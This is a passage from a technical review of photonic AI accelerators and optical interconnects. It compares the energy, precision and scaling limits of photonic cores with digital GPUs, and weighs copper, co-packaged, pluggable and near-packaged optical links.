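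| 128 × 128 | 0.08 pJ | 0.005 pJ |

Nvidia's B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts, according to *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026). That is about 0.44 picojoules for a multiplication and its addition, if they count as two operations. A 64×64 photonic core would easily use less energy than that if only its converters were counted.

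But weights pass through converters too. If each set of weights is used for M input vectors, loading it adds E/M of energy to every multiplication. This is negligible when M is in the thousands. In attention, M may be close to 1, and the energy per multiplication at 8 bits then rises to more than 5 picojoules, however large the core is.

A crossbar design reduces this overhead by using fast modulators for both matrices. N weight beams cross N input beams, so 2N modulators supply N² products at each step, and the detectors add up the products over many steps before each readout. Zhu and colleagues simulated eight small cores of each type, with 12 wavelengths, 8 bits and a 5 GHz clock. The crossbar was more energy-efficient than the B200, while meshes and ring banks lost much of their advantage to converters, data movement and control. The simulation includes memory traffic and laser power,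 which are missing from many published figures. However, these results are only simulated, and Zhu had helped to design the crossbar.

### Loss, noise and the number of bits

Every splitter, modulator and fibre joint loses light, so the laser has to emit more. Morison and colleagues assume 17 to 20 decibels of fixed loss in the kind of design they study, which means only 1 to 2% of the light gets through. Splitting the beam among many paths adds further loss. A laser that turns 10% of its electricity into light draws ten times as much electrical power as it emits in light.

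Noise limits how many bits of the result are meaningful. Each extra bit requires halving the noise relative to the signal. That takes twice as much light if most of the noise comes from the receiver's electronics, and four times as much if most of it comes from the random arrival of photons. Flicker in the laser and leakage between neighbouring wavelengths grow in proportion to the signal, so they limit precision no matter how much light is used.

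Designers can trade time for precision. *Scaling Photonic Tensor Cores with Unary and Homodyne Designs* examines cores that send each number as a stream of on-off pulses. The detector then only has to distinguish light from dark, but an 8-bit number may need 256 pulses.

### Weak nonlinearity and no optical memory

Between its matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Without it, all the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. At the powers used on a chip, light beams hardly affect one another, so most prototypes convert the light to current and apply the function electronically. *Demonstrating completeness in optical neural computing* (Tyszka, 2026) describes a silicon network that performs this step on the photonic chip, though the devices are still partly electronic.

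Photonic processors also have no optical equivalent of a memory chip. They store weights only as the settings of rings or interferometers, and most of these settings are lost when the power goes off. *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the power needed to hold the settings grows in proportion to the number of weights. Phase-change materials, which switch between a glassy and a crystalline state, keep their setting without power, but Zhu and colleagues warn that these materials wear out with repeated writing.

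### What III-V devices contribute

Besides supplying the light, III-V materials can help offset loss and provide nonlinearity and memory. A semiconductor optical amplifier, essentially a laser without mirrors, strengthens the light passing through it by stimulated emission. It also adds noise, because some electrons emit light at random and the device amplifies that light too. Its output levels off at high power, which limits large systems but could serve as a nonlinear function. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* considers thin InP layers on silicon for both amplifiers and nonlinear elements.

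In 2023 Zaijun Chen and colleagues at MIT built a neural network that used GaAs-based VCSELs to do arithmetic. They locked the lasers to a common source so they emitted in step, and encoded inputs and weights as shifts in the phase of the light. Where an input beam and a weight beam overlapped on a detector, their interference gave the product, and the detector added up successive products as charge. The team reported using about 7 femtojoules per operation.

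A later system by Ou and colleagues put the inputs on seven VCSELs and the weights on seven lithium niobate modulators. It computed with 5 to 6 bits of accuracy by the usual measure, according to Morison and colleagues. The projected speed was 0.98 trillion operations per second, but the experiments ran only one or two channels at a time.

Hewlett Packard Labs, the research arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, is developing a more general platform. IEEE Photonics Society's *2025 IEEE Study Leverages Silicon Photonics for Scalable and Sustainable AI Hardware* (2025) describes how Bassem Tossoun's team bonds InP or GaAs to a silicon wafer that already carries patterned light guides and germanium detectors. The chip can hold lasers, amplifiers, modulators, detectors and phase shifters that keep their setting. Tossoun presents these devices as building blocks for future accelerators, so the energy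 savings are still projected.

The memory comes from a film of aluminium oxide between the III-V layer and the silicon. A strong enough voltage changes the film's resistance, and the change persists after the voltage is removed, which makes the device a memristor. *High-speed and energy-efficient non-volatile silicon photonic memory based on heterogeneously integrated memresonator* describes rings 10 to 25 µm in radius with about 10 nm of oxide between GaAs and silicon. In *Energy efficient photonic memory based on electrically programmable embedded III-V/Si memristors*, an interferometer held a phase shift of about half a wavelength with no electrical power. *Heterogeneously Integrated Memristive Laser on Silicon with Non-Volatile Wavelength Tuning* (2024) reports a quantum-dot ring laser that uses the same effect to retain its wavelength setting.

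These devices may suit searching better than arithmetic. A content-addressable memory takes data and returns the addresses where they are stored, the reverse of an ordinary memory. A ternary version lets some stored bits match either 0 or 1, which is useful for looking up network routes. One optical method gives each bit two wavelengths, one for 0 and one for 1. Each stored row blocks the wavelength that matches its bit, or both wavelengths if the bit can match either value. A row that matches stays dark, and the amount of light from any other row indicates how many bits differ.

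London, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplexing in photonics as a resource for optical ternary content-addressable memory functionality*, adapted silicon microring circuits for ternary content-addressable search. Moschos, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear optical vector processing using linear silicon photonic circuits*, demonstrated searching and counting differences at 50 gigabits per second. Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Communications*, combined an array of III-V/silicon microring lasers with multi-state non-volatile memory for ternary search. Search avoids much of the precision problem because each bit only requires telling light from dark.

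### The processors of 2025

Two silicon photonic processors appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Dumé (2025) reported in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that Lightmatter's has four 128×128 cores and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts. The processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports accuracies close to those of 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining the models.

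The processor reaches this accuracy partly through its number format. Each block of numbers shares one scale factor, set by the largest number in the block, so small numbers lose less precision. The chip also amplifies each analogue sum before converting it to digital. A sum of 128 products can be 128 times as large as one product, and a converter that covers the whole range would miss small differences. With a gain of 8, the converter recovers three bits at the bottom of the range but cuts off any sum above an eighth of the maximum, which is acceptable if large sums are rare.

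Much of the multiplication is electronic. Zhu and colleagues explain that light carries the inputs across the chip, and electronic circuits apply the weights to the currents from the photodetectors. The processor also needs 1.6 watts of laser light. If the 78-watt figure excludes the laser, and the laser is 10% efficient, the total rises to 94 watts.

Lightelligence's PACE has a 64×64 core and more than 16,000 photonic components. It processes binary inputs, compares each result with an 8-bit threshold and feeds the new binary values back in. This loop solves Ising problems, which involve finding the best arrangement of many interacting yes-or-no choices. Each cycle takes as little as 3 nanoseconds, according to *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2025). Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* gives the optical part as 150 picoseconds, a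 twentieth of that time.

Dumé reported that PACE was 500 times faster than the best GPU systems, but Nature Asia described the 500-fold gain as a comparison with small photonic circuits and single components, so the figure is weak evidence that PACE is faster than GPUs. The Lightmatter and Lightelligence chips both get their light from lasers, and Morison and colleagues note that such systems do not use multiple wavelengths or optical amplifiers to compute.

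*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft computer that uses 16 green GaN microLEDs instead of a laser. The brightness of each LED represents an input. Lenses spread the light from each LED across a row of a liquid-crystal panel, whose pixels hold the weights, and silicon detectors collect the light from each column. Analogue circuits apply the nonlinear function and drive the LEDs again. Each pass around this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the passes repeat until the values stop changing. Nearby values converge to the same settled state, so small errors tend to correct themselves.

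The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, reconstructed one line of a medical-imaging test image, and found the best way to settle 46 financial transactions. It did only a small share of the classification, because a digital computer first used another 12,544 weights to reduce each 784-pixel image to 16 numbers.

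Kalinin and colleagues project 500 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 4.5 trillion for the best GPUs at the same precision. The projection assumes a speed of 2 GHz and 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the machine has. It also assumes networks that pass data repeatedly through the same weights, because the liquid crystals change too slowly for ordinary attention.

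### The strongest results of 2026

*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, April 2026) describes a complete system in a standard rack unit. The core is a 9×3 crossbar on silicon. Its light comes from a microcomb, a silicon nitride ring that turns one laser's light into many evenly spaced wavelengths, which fibre amplifiers then strengthen.

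A single pass had an error of about 19%, and averaging four passes reduced this to 11%. The system identified 98.1% of handwritten digits with averaging and about 91% without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, it reached 72.0% accuracy on 400 test images. The team projects a power consumption of 2.5 watts, which gives 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt. The 5.65 they quote for Nvidia's H200 is more than 200 times higher, though their core is far too small to spread the power used by its converters over enough operations.

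The Ning team's circuits classified images, outlined structures in medical scans and generated content with a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The team projects 9.5 trillion operations per second per watt with fixed weights and 4.6 trillion when both matrices change. The prototype used slow heaters that ran at 12,500 steps a second, so each four-section cell did about 50,000 multiplications a second. An external laser supplied a steady beam.

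*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a 16×16 core that performed the main matrix operations of a small four-layer BERT, including attention, on a news-sorting task. The core processed each matrix as a series of 16×16 tiles. The distribution of its outputs followed that of the electronic version.

### How far the design can scale

The highest projected speeds come from designs that multiply in wavelength, space and time at once, which Morison and colleagues call hypermultiplexed. Each modulator in a first bank writes a row of weights onto N wavelengths. A passive router then rearranges the light so that each of its K outputs carries one wavelength from every row. The chip splits each output S ways, and a second bank of modulators writes the inputs onto the same light. Detectors add up the products over time. At f symbols per second,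 this gives

operations per second = 2 × N × S × K × f

With N, S and K all at 16 and f at 32 billion, the formula gives 262 trillion, the figure Pappas and colleagues projected for such a system. In their experiments, they drove one weight modulator and one input modulator at a time.

In November 2026, Morison and colleagues calculated what happens when such a system includes noise and the power of all its analogue parts. Wavelengths packed too closely leak into one another, which limits N × f to about 1.1 terahertz for 4-bit results in the usual 1550 nm band. Today's amplifiers impose a tighter limit. Each can deliver only so much total power, and more wavelengths and more copies leave less light for each detector. They compare their best designs with published figures for digital chips, in trillions of operations per second per watt:

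| Precision | Best photonic design | Digital chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bits | 3.9 | about 12 (IBM's NorthPole) |
| 4 bits | 1.4 | 6.1 to 6.7, and 12.3 for Nvidia's B300 |
| 8 bits | 0.025 | 2.8 to 4.5 |

Bits of analogue accuracy don't correspond exactly to a digital number format such as the 4-bit floating point used by the B300. But the comparison favours the photonic side because its figures leave out memory, the connection to a host computer and cooling, while the digital figures cover the whole package.

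Halving the power that III-V amplifiers draw would raise efficiency by only about 10% for 2-bit results and 50% for 6-bit ones, which is not enough. Cutting the loss at each joint between chips matters at least as much, which is a reason to build lasers, amplifiers and modulators into one chip.

These results seem to conflict with the simulation in which a crossbar beat the B200. The crossbar had small 8×8 cores and encoded the product differently, and Morison's model includes amplifier noise and saturation. So the analysis doesn't rule out every photonic design, but the measured systems give little support to the more optimistic simulation. Lightmatter's processor, by far the most complete of these systems, achieves about 0.84 trillion operations per second per watt.

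### The whole computer, and narrower uses

The B300 in the table is a generation older than Rubin, so a photonic processor designed now faces a stronger competitor. Even a perfect optical core would save only the energy used for arithmetic. Lightmatter acknowledges that memory access and data movement use at least as much energy as computation. If they use half the total, multiplication that used no energy would at best halve it, and a core that used a fifth as much energy as a digital one would make the whole computer about 1.7 times as efficient.

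Advocates reply that photonic processors don't have to replace GPUs to be useful. Lightmatter expects them to start as specialised accelerators and notes that AI increasingly runs on 4-bit numbers, which suits analogue hardware. Meyer and colleagues see the best prospects where one large layer with fixed weights runs repeatedly and low delay matters more than total throughput. PACE's Ising problems fit that description. For language models, the 2026 hardware survey cites modelling in which optics saves energy mainly with large models and large batches.

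The argument about delay is the most convincing, because an optical core finishes a multiplication in one step while a digital array passes data through many. But the market for tasks that need short delays is much smaller than the market for AI chips, and companies have pursued the larger one. According to the same survey, firms that set out to compute with light have found their nearest market in optical communication. When Lightmatter's founder, Nick Harris, introduced the processor his company described in Nature, he said that today's problem is connecting millions of chips.

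## The limits of copper, and optics beside the chip, 2022 to 2026

Processors have gained speed much faster than the links between them. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak arithmetic speed of server chips tripled every two years, while the bandwidth of the links between chips grew 1.4-fold every two years. Over the two decades they studied, that compounds to a factor of 60,000 for arithmetic and 30 for links. Part of the gap comes from the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which the same team credits with more than a tenfold gain in speed. Chips that calculate with shorter numbers can often send shorter numbers too.

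Newer estimates that compare speeds in the same number format show a smaller gap. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, which is 2.6-fold growth every two years. Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, estimated that from 2020 to 2025 16-bit speed grew 48% a year and network capacity grew 25 to 32%, or 2.2-fold against 1.6- to 1.7-fold over two years. Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator that benefits from demand for bandwidth, but the compute figure is easy to check against Nvidia's specifications.

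NVLink, the scale-up link between Nvidia's GPUs, has recently done better than either comparison suggests. The speeds below count both directions and come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and, for Rubin, from Nvidia's revised specification.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit operations per second | NVLink | Bytes per 1,000 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 quadrillion | 0.6 TB/s | 1.9 |
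| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 quadrillion | 0.9 TB/s | 0.91 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 quadrillion | 1.8 TB/s | 0.80 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 quadrillion | 3 TB/s | 0.75 |

The Rubin figure for arithmetic comes from NVIDIA's specification of 160 billion billion operations per second for 40,000 GPUs. The ratio halved between the A100 and the H100 but has fallen by less than a fifth since. It has fallen more at 4 bits. Tom's Hardware reported that Rubin is 5 times as fast as Blackwell, the B200's generation, for running models and 3.5 times as fast for training, while NVLink is only 1.7 times as fast.

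Nvidia kept up by adding links, from 6 on the V100 of 2017 to 18 on the H100, each at 50 gigabytes per second. The B200 still has 18 links, but each runs twice as fast. Both methods are now reaching their limits, because the chip's edge has no room for many more links and copper carries faster signals over shorter distances.

### The crowded edge of the chip

A processor's arithmetic capacity grows with the area of its silicon, but its connections have to leave through the perimeter, which engineers call the shoreline. TSMC plans to enlarge its packages from 5.5 reticles to 14. If the shape stayed the same, the area would grow 2.5-fold and the perimeter only 1.6-fold.

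Memory takes up most of that perimeter because HBM must be very close to the processor. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) describes a package with four processor dies in a row and 16 stacks of memory along the two long sides. Only the two short ends are free for links to other packages.

Each lane also needs its own pair of wires. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, the B200's 1.8 TB/s takes 72 lanes, 36 each way, so a rack of 72 GPUs needs 5,184 pairs. This matches Kohli and Teissier's count of more than 5,000 copper cables, totaling 3.2 km, in Nvidia's NVL72 rack.

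### Why copper runs out after a metre

A 200-gigabit lane uses four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits. With the extra bits needed for error correction, the lane sends 106 billion symbols a second. The signal can alternate between levels at up to half that rate, or 53 GHz.

Two effects weaken such a signal. A rapidly alternating current crowds into the surface of the wire, in a layer only about 0.3 µm deep at 53 GHz, so the wire's resistance rises with the square root of the frequency. The insulation also absorbs a little energy each time the electric field reverses, and this loss is proportional to the frequency. Together they give

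loss in decibels ≈ (a × √f + b × f) × length

where f is the frequency and a and b depend on the cable. Every 10 decibels reduces the power to a tenth. Kohli and Teissier put the loss between a processor and the socket at the edge of its circuit board at 22 decibels, so about 0.6% of the signal's power reaches the socket.

Circuits at the two ends can undo much of the damage by boosting the high frequencies and subtracting the smeared remains of earlier symbols, but they use power and work only up to a point. At this speed, which the industry calls the 224-gigabit class, a passive cable reaches about 1 metre. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), copper therefore confines a scale-up group to one rack of roughly 72 to 144 GPUs.

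Doubling the speed again would be much harder. For illustration, a receiver might tolerate 40 decibels of loss, with 20 from the circuit boards and connectors and 20 from a one-metre cable. If the frequency doubles and the loss rises only with its square root, the boards and connectors lose 28 decibels, leaving 12 for the cable. The cable now loses 28 decibels per metre, so it can be about 40 centimetres long. If loss in the insulation dominates, the loss doubles with the frequency, and the boards and connectors use up all 40 decibels. Bernadskiy and colleagues likewise expect a reach of tens of centimetres at 448 gigabits per second. Engineers could use more voltage levels instead of a higher frequency, but the levels would be closer together, so noise would cause more errors.

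A chip inside the cable can restore the signal partway. Kohli and Teissier estimate that this adds 1.1 pJ/bit and extends the reach to 3 metres. The total, about 6 pJ/bit, is still lower than their figure for co-packaged optics, but the cables take up as much room as before.

The one-metre limit matters because companies want larger groups of GPUs. Nvidia's scale-up groups have grown from 8 GPUs to 72, with 1,152 planned, according to *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026). Models have grown too. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026). At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, so they would need at least 22 Rubin GPUs even if they filled 90% of each GPU's memory. The working data for users' conversations needs more GPUs.

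### What each kind of link costs in power

Optical fibre removes the distance limit, but converting signals to light and back takes energy. The table applies Kohli and Teissier's whole-link estimates to the bandwidth of a B200 (14.4 terabits per second) and a Rubin GPU (24 terabits per second).

| Link | pJ/bit | Per B200 | Per Rubin GPU | Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive copper, up to 1 m | 5 | 72 W | 120 W | 8.6 kW |
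| Silicon-photonic CPO | 8 | 115 W | 192 W | 13.8 kW |
| Pluggable without signal processing | 10 | 144 W | 240 W | 17.3 kW |
| Pluggable with signal processing | 13.5 | 194 W | 324 W | 23.3 kW |

A conventional pluggable contains a signal processor that corrects the signal after it crosses the circuit board. The "linear" pluggable in the third row leaves this chip out, so the GPU or switch has to do more of the correction. CPO shortens the electrical path from several centimetres to a few millimetres, so both ends need less correction. Kohli and Teissier put Nvidia's and Broadcom's optical engines, the units that convert between electricity and light, at about 6.7 pJ/bit. The short electrical connection to the processor or switch chip adds the remaining 1.3 pJ/bit.

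CPO of this kind therefore uses 60% more energy than copper wherever copper can reach. Its advantages inside a scale-up network are distance and density. In a scale-out network, where pluggables are already the norm, CPO saves 5.5 pJ/bit, or about 20 watts per Rubin GPU on the link to its first switch.

Other estimates are higher. Bernadskiy and colleagues give 21 pJ/bit for a conventional pluggable, 13 for a linear one and 12 for ordinary CPO. They work at Lightmatter, and they put its rival optical platform, Passage, at 3.3 to 4.3 pJ/bit. A figure from Nvidia supports the higher estimate for pluggables. The company said in 2024 that using them for NVLink would have taken 20 kilowatts in a 120-kilowatt rack, which works out to 19 pJ/bit at the rack's 1,037 terabits per second.

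Both sets of estimates put CPO about 40% below a conventional pluggable. They differ on whether it beats a linear pluggable, with a gap of 20% in Kohli and Teissier's figures and 8% in Bernadskiy's. They differ because much of CPO's saving depends on simplifying the electrical circuits in the processor. If the optical engines spread out around a large package and the wires to them grow longer, those circuits have to stay powerful, and most of the saving disappears.

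### From the laser to the amplifier

*Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane*, a review from Hewlett Packard Labs, follows the light through one lane of a CPO link. It uses measured properties of a fast silicon microring and assumes typical losses for the other parts.

1. An InP laser in a separate module emits 14.2 milliwatts per lane at 1310 nm. A fibre carries the light to the optical engine, where the joint loses 1 decibel, leaving 11.3 milliwatts.
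2. The light passes a microring modulator. A driver circuit swings 1.8 volts across the ring, which moves its resonance by 59 picometres (trillionths of a metre), about a ninth of the resonance's width. The share of light that gets past the ring varies between 38% and 55%, in four steps. The difference between the brightest and the darkest level is therefore 17% of the input, or 1.9 milliwatts.
3. The light guides on the chip, the joint with the outgoing fibre and the fibre itself take another 3.5 decibels, so the difference shrinks to 0.85 milliwatts.
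4. At the far end, a detector made of germanium and silicon turns the light into a current of somewhat less than a milliampere. An amplifier converts the current into a voltage large enough for the receiving circuit to tell the four levels apart.

The laser is the only III-V device in this chain, whereas many pluggables use an EML, which has both the laser and the modulator on InP.

Heat moves the ring's resonance by 55 to 80 picometres per degree, so a change of about one degree shifts it as far as the data signal does. The ring also absorbs nearly 6 milliwatts of laser light, and the resulting heat moves the resonance by 920 picometres, more than 15 times the shift from the data.

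The review proposes designing the ring for the temperature at which it will run. Drawing the radius 17 nanometres smaller leaves the cold ring's resonance about 2.7 nanometres short of its target. When the link starts, the warm package and the absorbed laser light make up most of the difference. A 3.4-milliwatt heater supplies most of the rest, and a control circuit adjusts it as the temperature changes. The heater uses about 0.013 pJ/bit, so tuning takes little energy as long as the control loop keeps up.

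Microrings tuned to different wavelengths can also share a fibre. Lightmatter's design puts up to 16 wavelengths into one fibre, each carrying 112 gigabits per second, for a total of 1.8 terabits per second. With this design, a Rubin GPU would need 7 outgoing fibres, compared with 60 if each fibre carried one 200-gigabit lane. The design needs a laser source with 16 accurately spaced wavelengths, and one failed ring can disturb the other channels on its fibre.

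### How much energy the laser uses

Engineers state optical power in decibels relative to one milliwatt (dBm), so that they can add up losses. If a receiver needs a signal of S dBm and the link loses L decibels on the way, the laser's share of the energy per bit is

E = 10^((S + L) / 10) ÷ (η × data rate)

where η is the laser's wall-plug efficiency. With the power in milliwatts and the data rate in gigabits per second, the result is in picojoules.

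For 200-gigabit lanes, the industry standard sets the receiver sensitivity at −3.2 dBm. The Hewlett Packard budget lists losses of 1.0 decibel at the input joint, 7.7 in the modulator, 1.5 on the chip, 1.0 at the output joint and 1.0 in the fibre. A reserve of 2.5 decibels for ageing and variation brings the total to 14.7 decibels, so the laser must deliver 11.5 dBm, or about 14 milliwatts.

The efficiency, η, is less certain. *High Power CW Laser for Co-Packaged Optics* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), from a joint project of Lumentum and Facebook, reported more than 10% for a prototype that sent over 500 milliwatts out of its fibre. Lumentum's *UHP Laser Sources for CPO* lists lasers with an efficiency above 20%, though that figure probably leaves out the loss between laser and fibre. The formula gives 0.71 pJ/bit when η is 10% and 0.35 pJ/bit when it is 20%.

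The laser accounts for only 4 to 9% of the 8 pJ/bit used by a co-packaged optics (CPO) link. Doubling its efficiency from 10% to 20% would save about 8 of the 192 watts per Rubin GPU, so better III-V lasers would do little to reduce the power these links use. Cutting optical loss by 3 decibels would save the same amount, because it also halves the laser power.

Heat is the main reason for keeping the laser in a separate module. Lumentum's lasers produce up to 350 milliwatts at 50 °C but only 235 at 70 °C. The company's *External Laser Source (ELS) Module with Ultra-High-Power Laser* adds that several optical engines can share one source. At 14 milliwatts per lane, a 350-milliwatt laser could supply about 24 lanes, ignoring any loss from splitting the beam.

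### Switches with optics inside

The first CPO products are switches for the scale-out network, where switches previously used pluggable modules. Broadcom's Bailly switch handles 51.2 terabits per second. Nvidia announced its photonic switches in March 2025 and claimed they needed a quarter as many lasers as pluggable modules and were 3.5 times as power-efficient.

The laser claim is plausible against pluggables built on EMLs. These need a laser for every lane, so a CW laser that feeds four lanes gives exactly the claimed reduction. The gain is smaller over silicon photonic pluggables, which already share lasers. Published estimates of 13.5 and 8 pJ/bit imply a 1.7-fold power improvement, about half of what Nvidia claims. Nvidia probably compared only the optics at the switch, not the whole link.

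Meta presented the results of its CPO reliability tests in 2025. According to Kohli and Teissier's summary, optical units of 0.8 terabits per second ran for more than a million device-hours under stressful conditions without a link flap (a brief loss of connection). The average time between link failures was about five times as long as for pluggables.

Zero flaps in a million hours is a good result, but it rules out only rates above about three per million hours, with 95% confidence. A cluster with 10,000 such links would reach a million device-hours in 100 hours, so the test is still consistent with a flap every day or two. Kohli and Teissier also say that fewer restarts would cut the cost of training by about half. This looks too high, because it could be true only if link problems accounted for at least half the cost of the training run.

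In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced what it called the first large-scale CPO deployment, which connects more than 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reproduces the company's release. Each switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second, or 576 lanes, and 18 removable light sources, so each source serves 32 lanes. Each source must supply roughly 450 milliwatts of light under the Hewlett Packard budget.

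Lambda compared the switches with ones that use pluggables:

| | Pluggable | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughput | baseline | the same |
| Delay within a rack | baseline | 3.8% lower |
| Delay across a pod of many racks | baseline | 10.1% lower |
| Median temperature of the optics | 51 °C | 36 °C |

Equal throughput is expected, because the ports run at the same speed with either kind of optics. The gains are in delay, power and reliability. Lambda's release includes no power measurement, but it does include an Nvidia executive's claim of up to 15 times higher reliability, which is three times the improvement in Meta's test. Lambda and Nvidia both have a stake in the product.

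### Copper in the rack, optics between racks

Scale-up networks carry far more traffic than these switches, and Nvidia still plans to build them mostly from copper. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the company's rule as using "copper where they can, and optics where they must". Their best estimate of the roadmap after Nvidia's March 2026 conference, where the number in each name counts the GPUs, is:

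| GPU generation | System | Within each rack | Between racks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin | NVL72 | copper | none |
| Rubin Ultra | NVL144 | copper | none |
| Rubin Ultra | NVL288 | copper | copper, joining two racks |
| Rubin Ultra | NVL576 | copper | CPO, joining eight racks |
| Feynman | NVL1152 | probably copper | CPO, joining eight racks |

In the two largest systems, the optics sit beside the switch chips, not beside the GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to make few NVL576 systems, mainly as tests. They are less sure about NVL1152, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told financial analysts it would be "all CPO", but Nvidia's technical blog mentioned optics only between racks.

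A bit travelling between racks in such a system goes over copper to a switch, over fibre to a switch in the other rack and over copper again to its destination. At Kohli and Teissier's rates this takes at least 5 + 8 + 5 = 18 pJ, compared with 10 pJ for two copper hops within a rack. Software would therefore still save energy by keeping the heaviest traffic inside a rack.

Power will become a larger problem as bandwidth grows. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* puts the planned bandwidth of a 1,152-GPU group at 10,000 TB/s, or 8.7 TB/s per GPU. If that figure counts both directions, each GPU's links would use about 350 watts with copper or 560 watts with today's co-packaged optics.

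Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, so 30 metres adds 150 nanoseconds of delay. Bernadskiy and colleagues give 100 to 250 nanoseconds as the usual delay of a scale-up network, so optics can't extend such a network across a whole building without slowing it down.

Huawei's CloudMatrix system instead joins 384 AI processors with an entirely optical scale-up network built from ordinary pluggable modules. The network uses more power than CPO would, but Huawei could build it from available parts. For some builders, connecting a larger group of processors can be worth the extra electricity.

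Nvidia is also preparing to move optics closer to the GPU. In October 2026 it showed a prototype called Optics-on-Interposer (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs*). Current optical engines sit on the organic base of the package, a kind of miniature circuit board. The prototype puts them on the silicon interposer, the finely wired slab that carries the processor and its memory. Wires on an interposer can be much shorter and more densely packed, so more data can cross each millimetre of edge, and each bit needs less energy.

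Lightmatter goes further by placing the optics underneath the processor. Bernadskiy and colleagues report a distance of less than 100 µm between the electrical circuits and the optics. Signals can then leave from anywhere on the chip's surface instead of only from its edge. This is the most direct solution to the shoreline problem, but it puts temperature-sensitive microrings under the hottest part of the machine.

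### Repair, yield and heat

Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, warn that engineers have concentrated on energy per bit and neglected what happens after installation. Transceivers are among the parts that data centres replace most often, and a fault in a co-packaged engine or in a laser grown into the chip may mean replacing the whole package or board.

Builders of CPO reply that they have moved the least reliable part, the laser, into a removable module. The remaining failures seem to be rare. Kohli and Teissier cite a rate for Broadcom's Bailly switch of fewer than 66 unrepairable failures per billion hours for each 0.8 terabits per second of capacity. The switch has 64 times that capacity, so at that rate it would have one such failure about every 27 years, and a network of 1,000 switches would have one about every ten days.

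If its optics sat beside the chip, a Rubin GPU with 12 terabits per second of optical bandwidth in each direction would have 15 units. If these failed at the same rate, a group of 1,152 GPUs would lose one GPU to its optics about every five weeks, unless the designers included spare lanes. The operator could probably tolerate that, but each failure would destroy a far more expensive part than a pluggable module.

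Manufacturing yield follows similar arithmetic. If a package has 16 optical engines and the factory attaches each one successfully 99% of the time, all 16 are attached successfully in only 85% of packages. At 99.9%, the share rises to 98%. A factory can test engines and discard the bad ones before attaching them, but it can't test the attachment in advance. For a GPU, every failed attachment also puts the processor and its stacks of memory at risk. This is a good reason to begin with switches, which have no such memory.

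Heat is a greater concern beside a GPU than beside a switch. A GPU's power can jump by hundreds of watts when a calculation starts or stops, and a change of one degree is enough to affect a microring. The industry's standard for 3.2-terabit engines requires those without built-in lasers to work anywhere between 15 and 85 °C. The heaters described above can correct for normal drift using little energy, but they have less margin for a sudden change because they can only add heat. If the ring becomes too hot, the most the control circuit can do is turn the heater off. Lambda's optics ran at a steady 36 °C, but they were in liquid-cooled switches.

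Yi and Wilkerson also object that CPO limits the buyer's choices. A data centre can buy pluggables from many suppliers and upgrade them separately from its processors, whereas with CPO the maker of the processor or switch chooses the optics, and the two are upgraded together. The industry has begun to set standards for the engines and the external laser modules, which should help, but the connection between the engine and the processor still varies between designs.

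### Near-packaged optics and copper's longer life

Near-packaged optics (NPO) avoids several of these problems by putting the optical engine on the circuit board beside the package. A technician can replace the engine, a defective one doesn't ruin an expensive package, and the engine gets less heat from the processor. Yi and Wilkerson see such designs as a sensible compromise.

NPO uses more energy than CPO because the signal has to cross a few centimetres of board. It should use less than a linear pluggable. Kohli and Teissier put CPO at 8 pJ/bit and a linear pluggable at 10, so a replaceable engine would use at most 2 pJ/bit more than CPO, or 48 watts per Rubin GPU. For scale-out links, which carry less than a sixth of the traffic, the difference would be at most 7 watts, and the case for NPO is strong. The case is weaker for scale-up links. The wires to an NPO engine still have to leave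 through the edge of the package, so NPO extends a link's reach without easing the shoreline limit.

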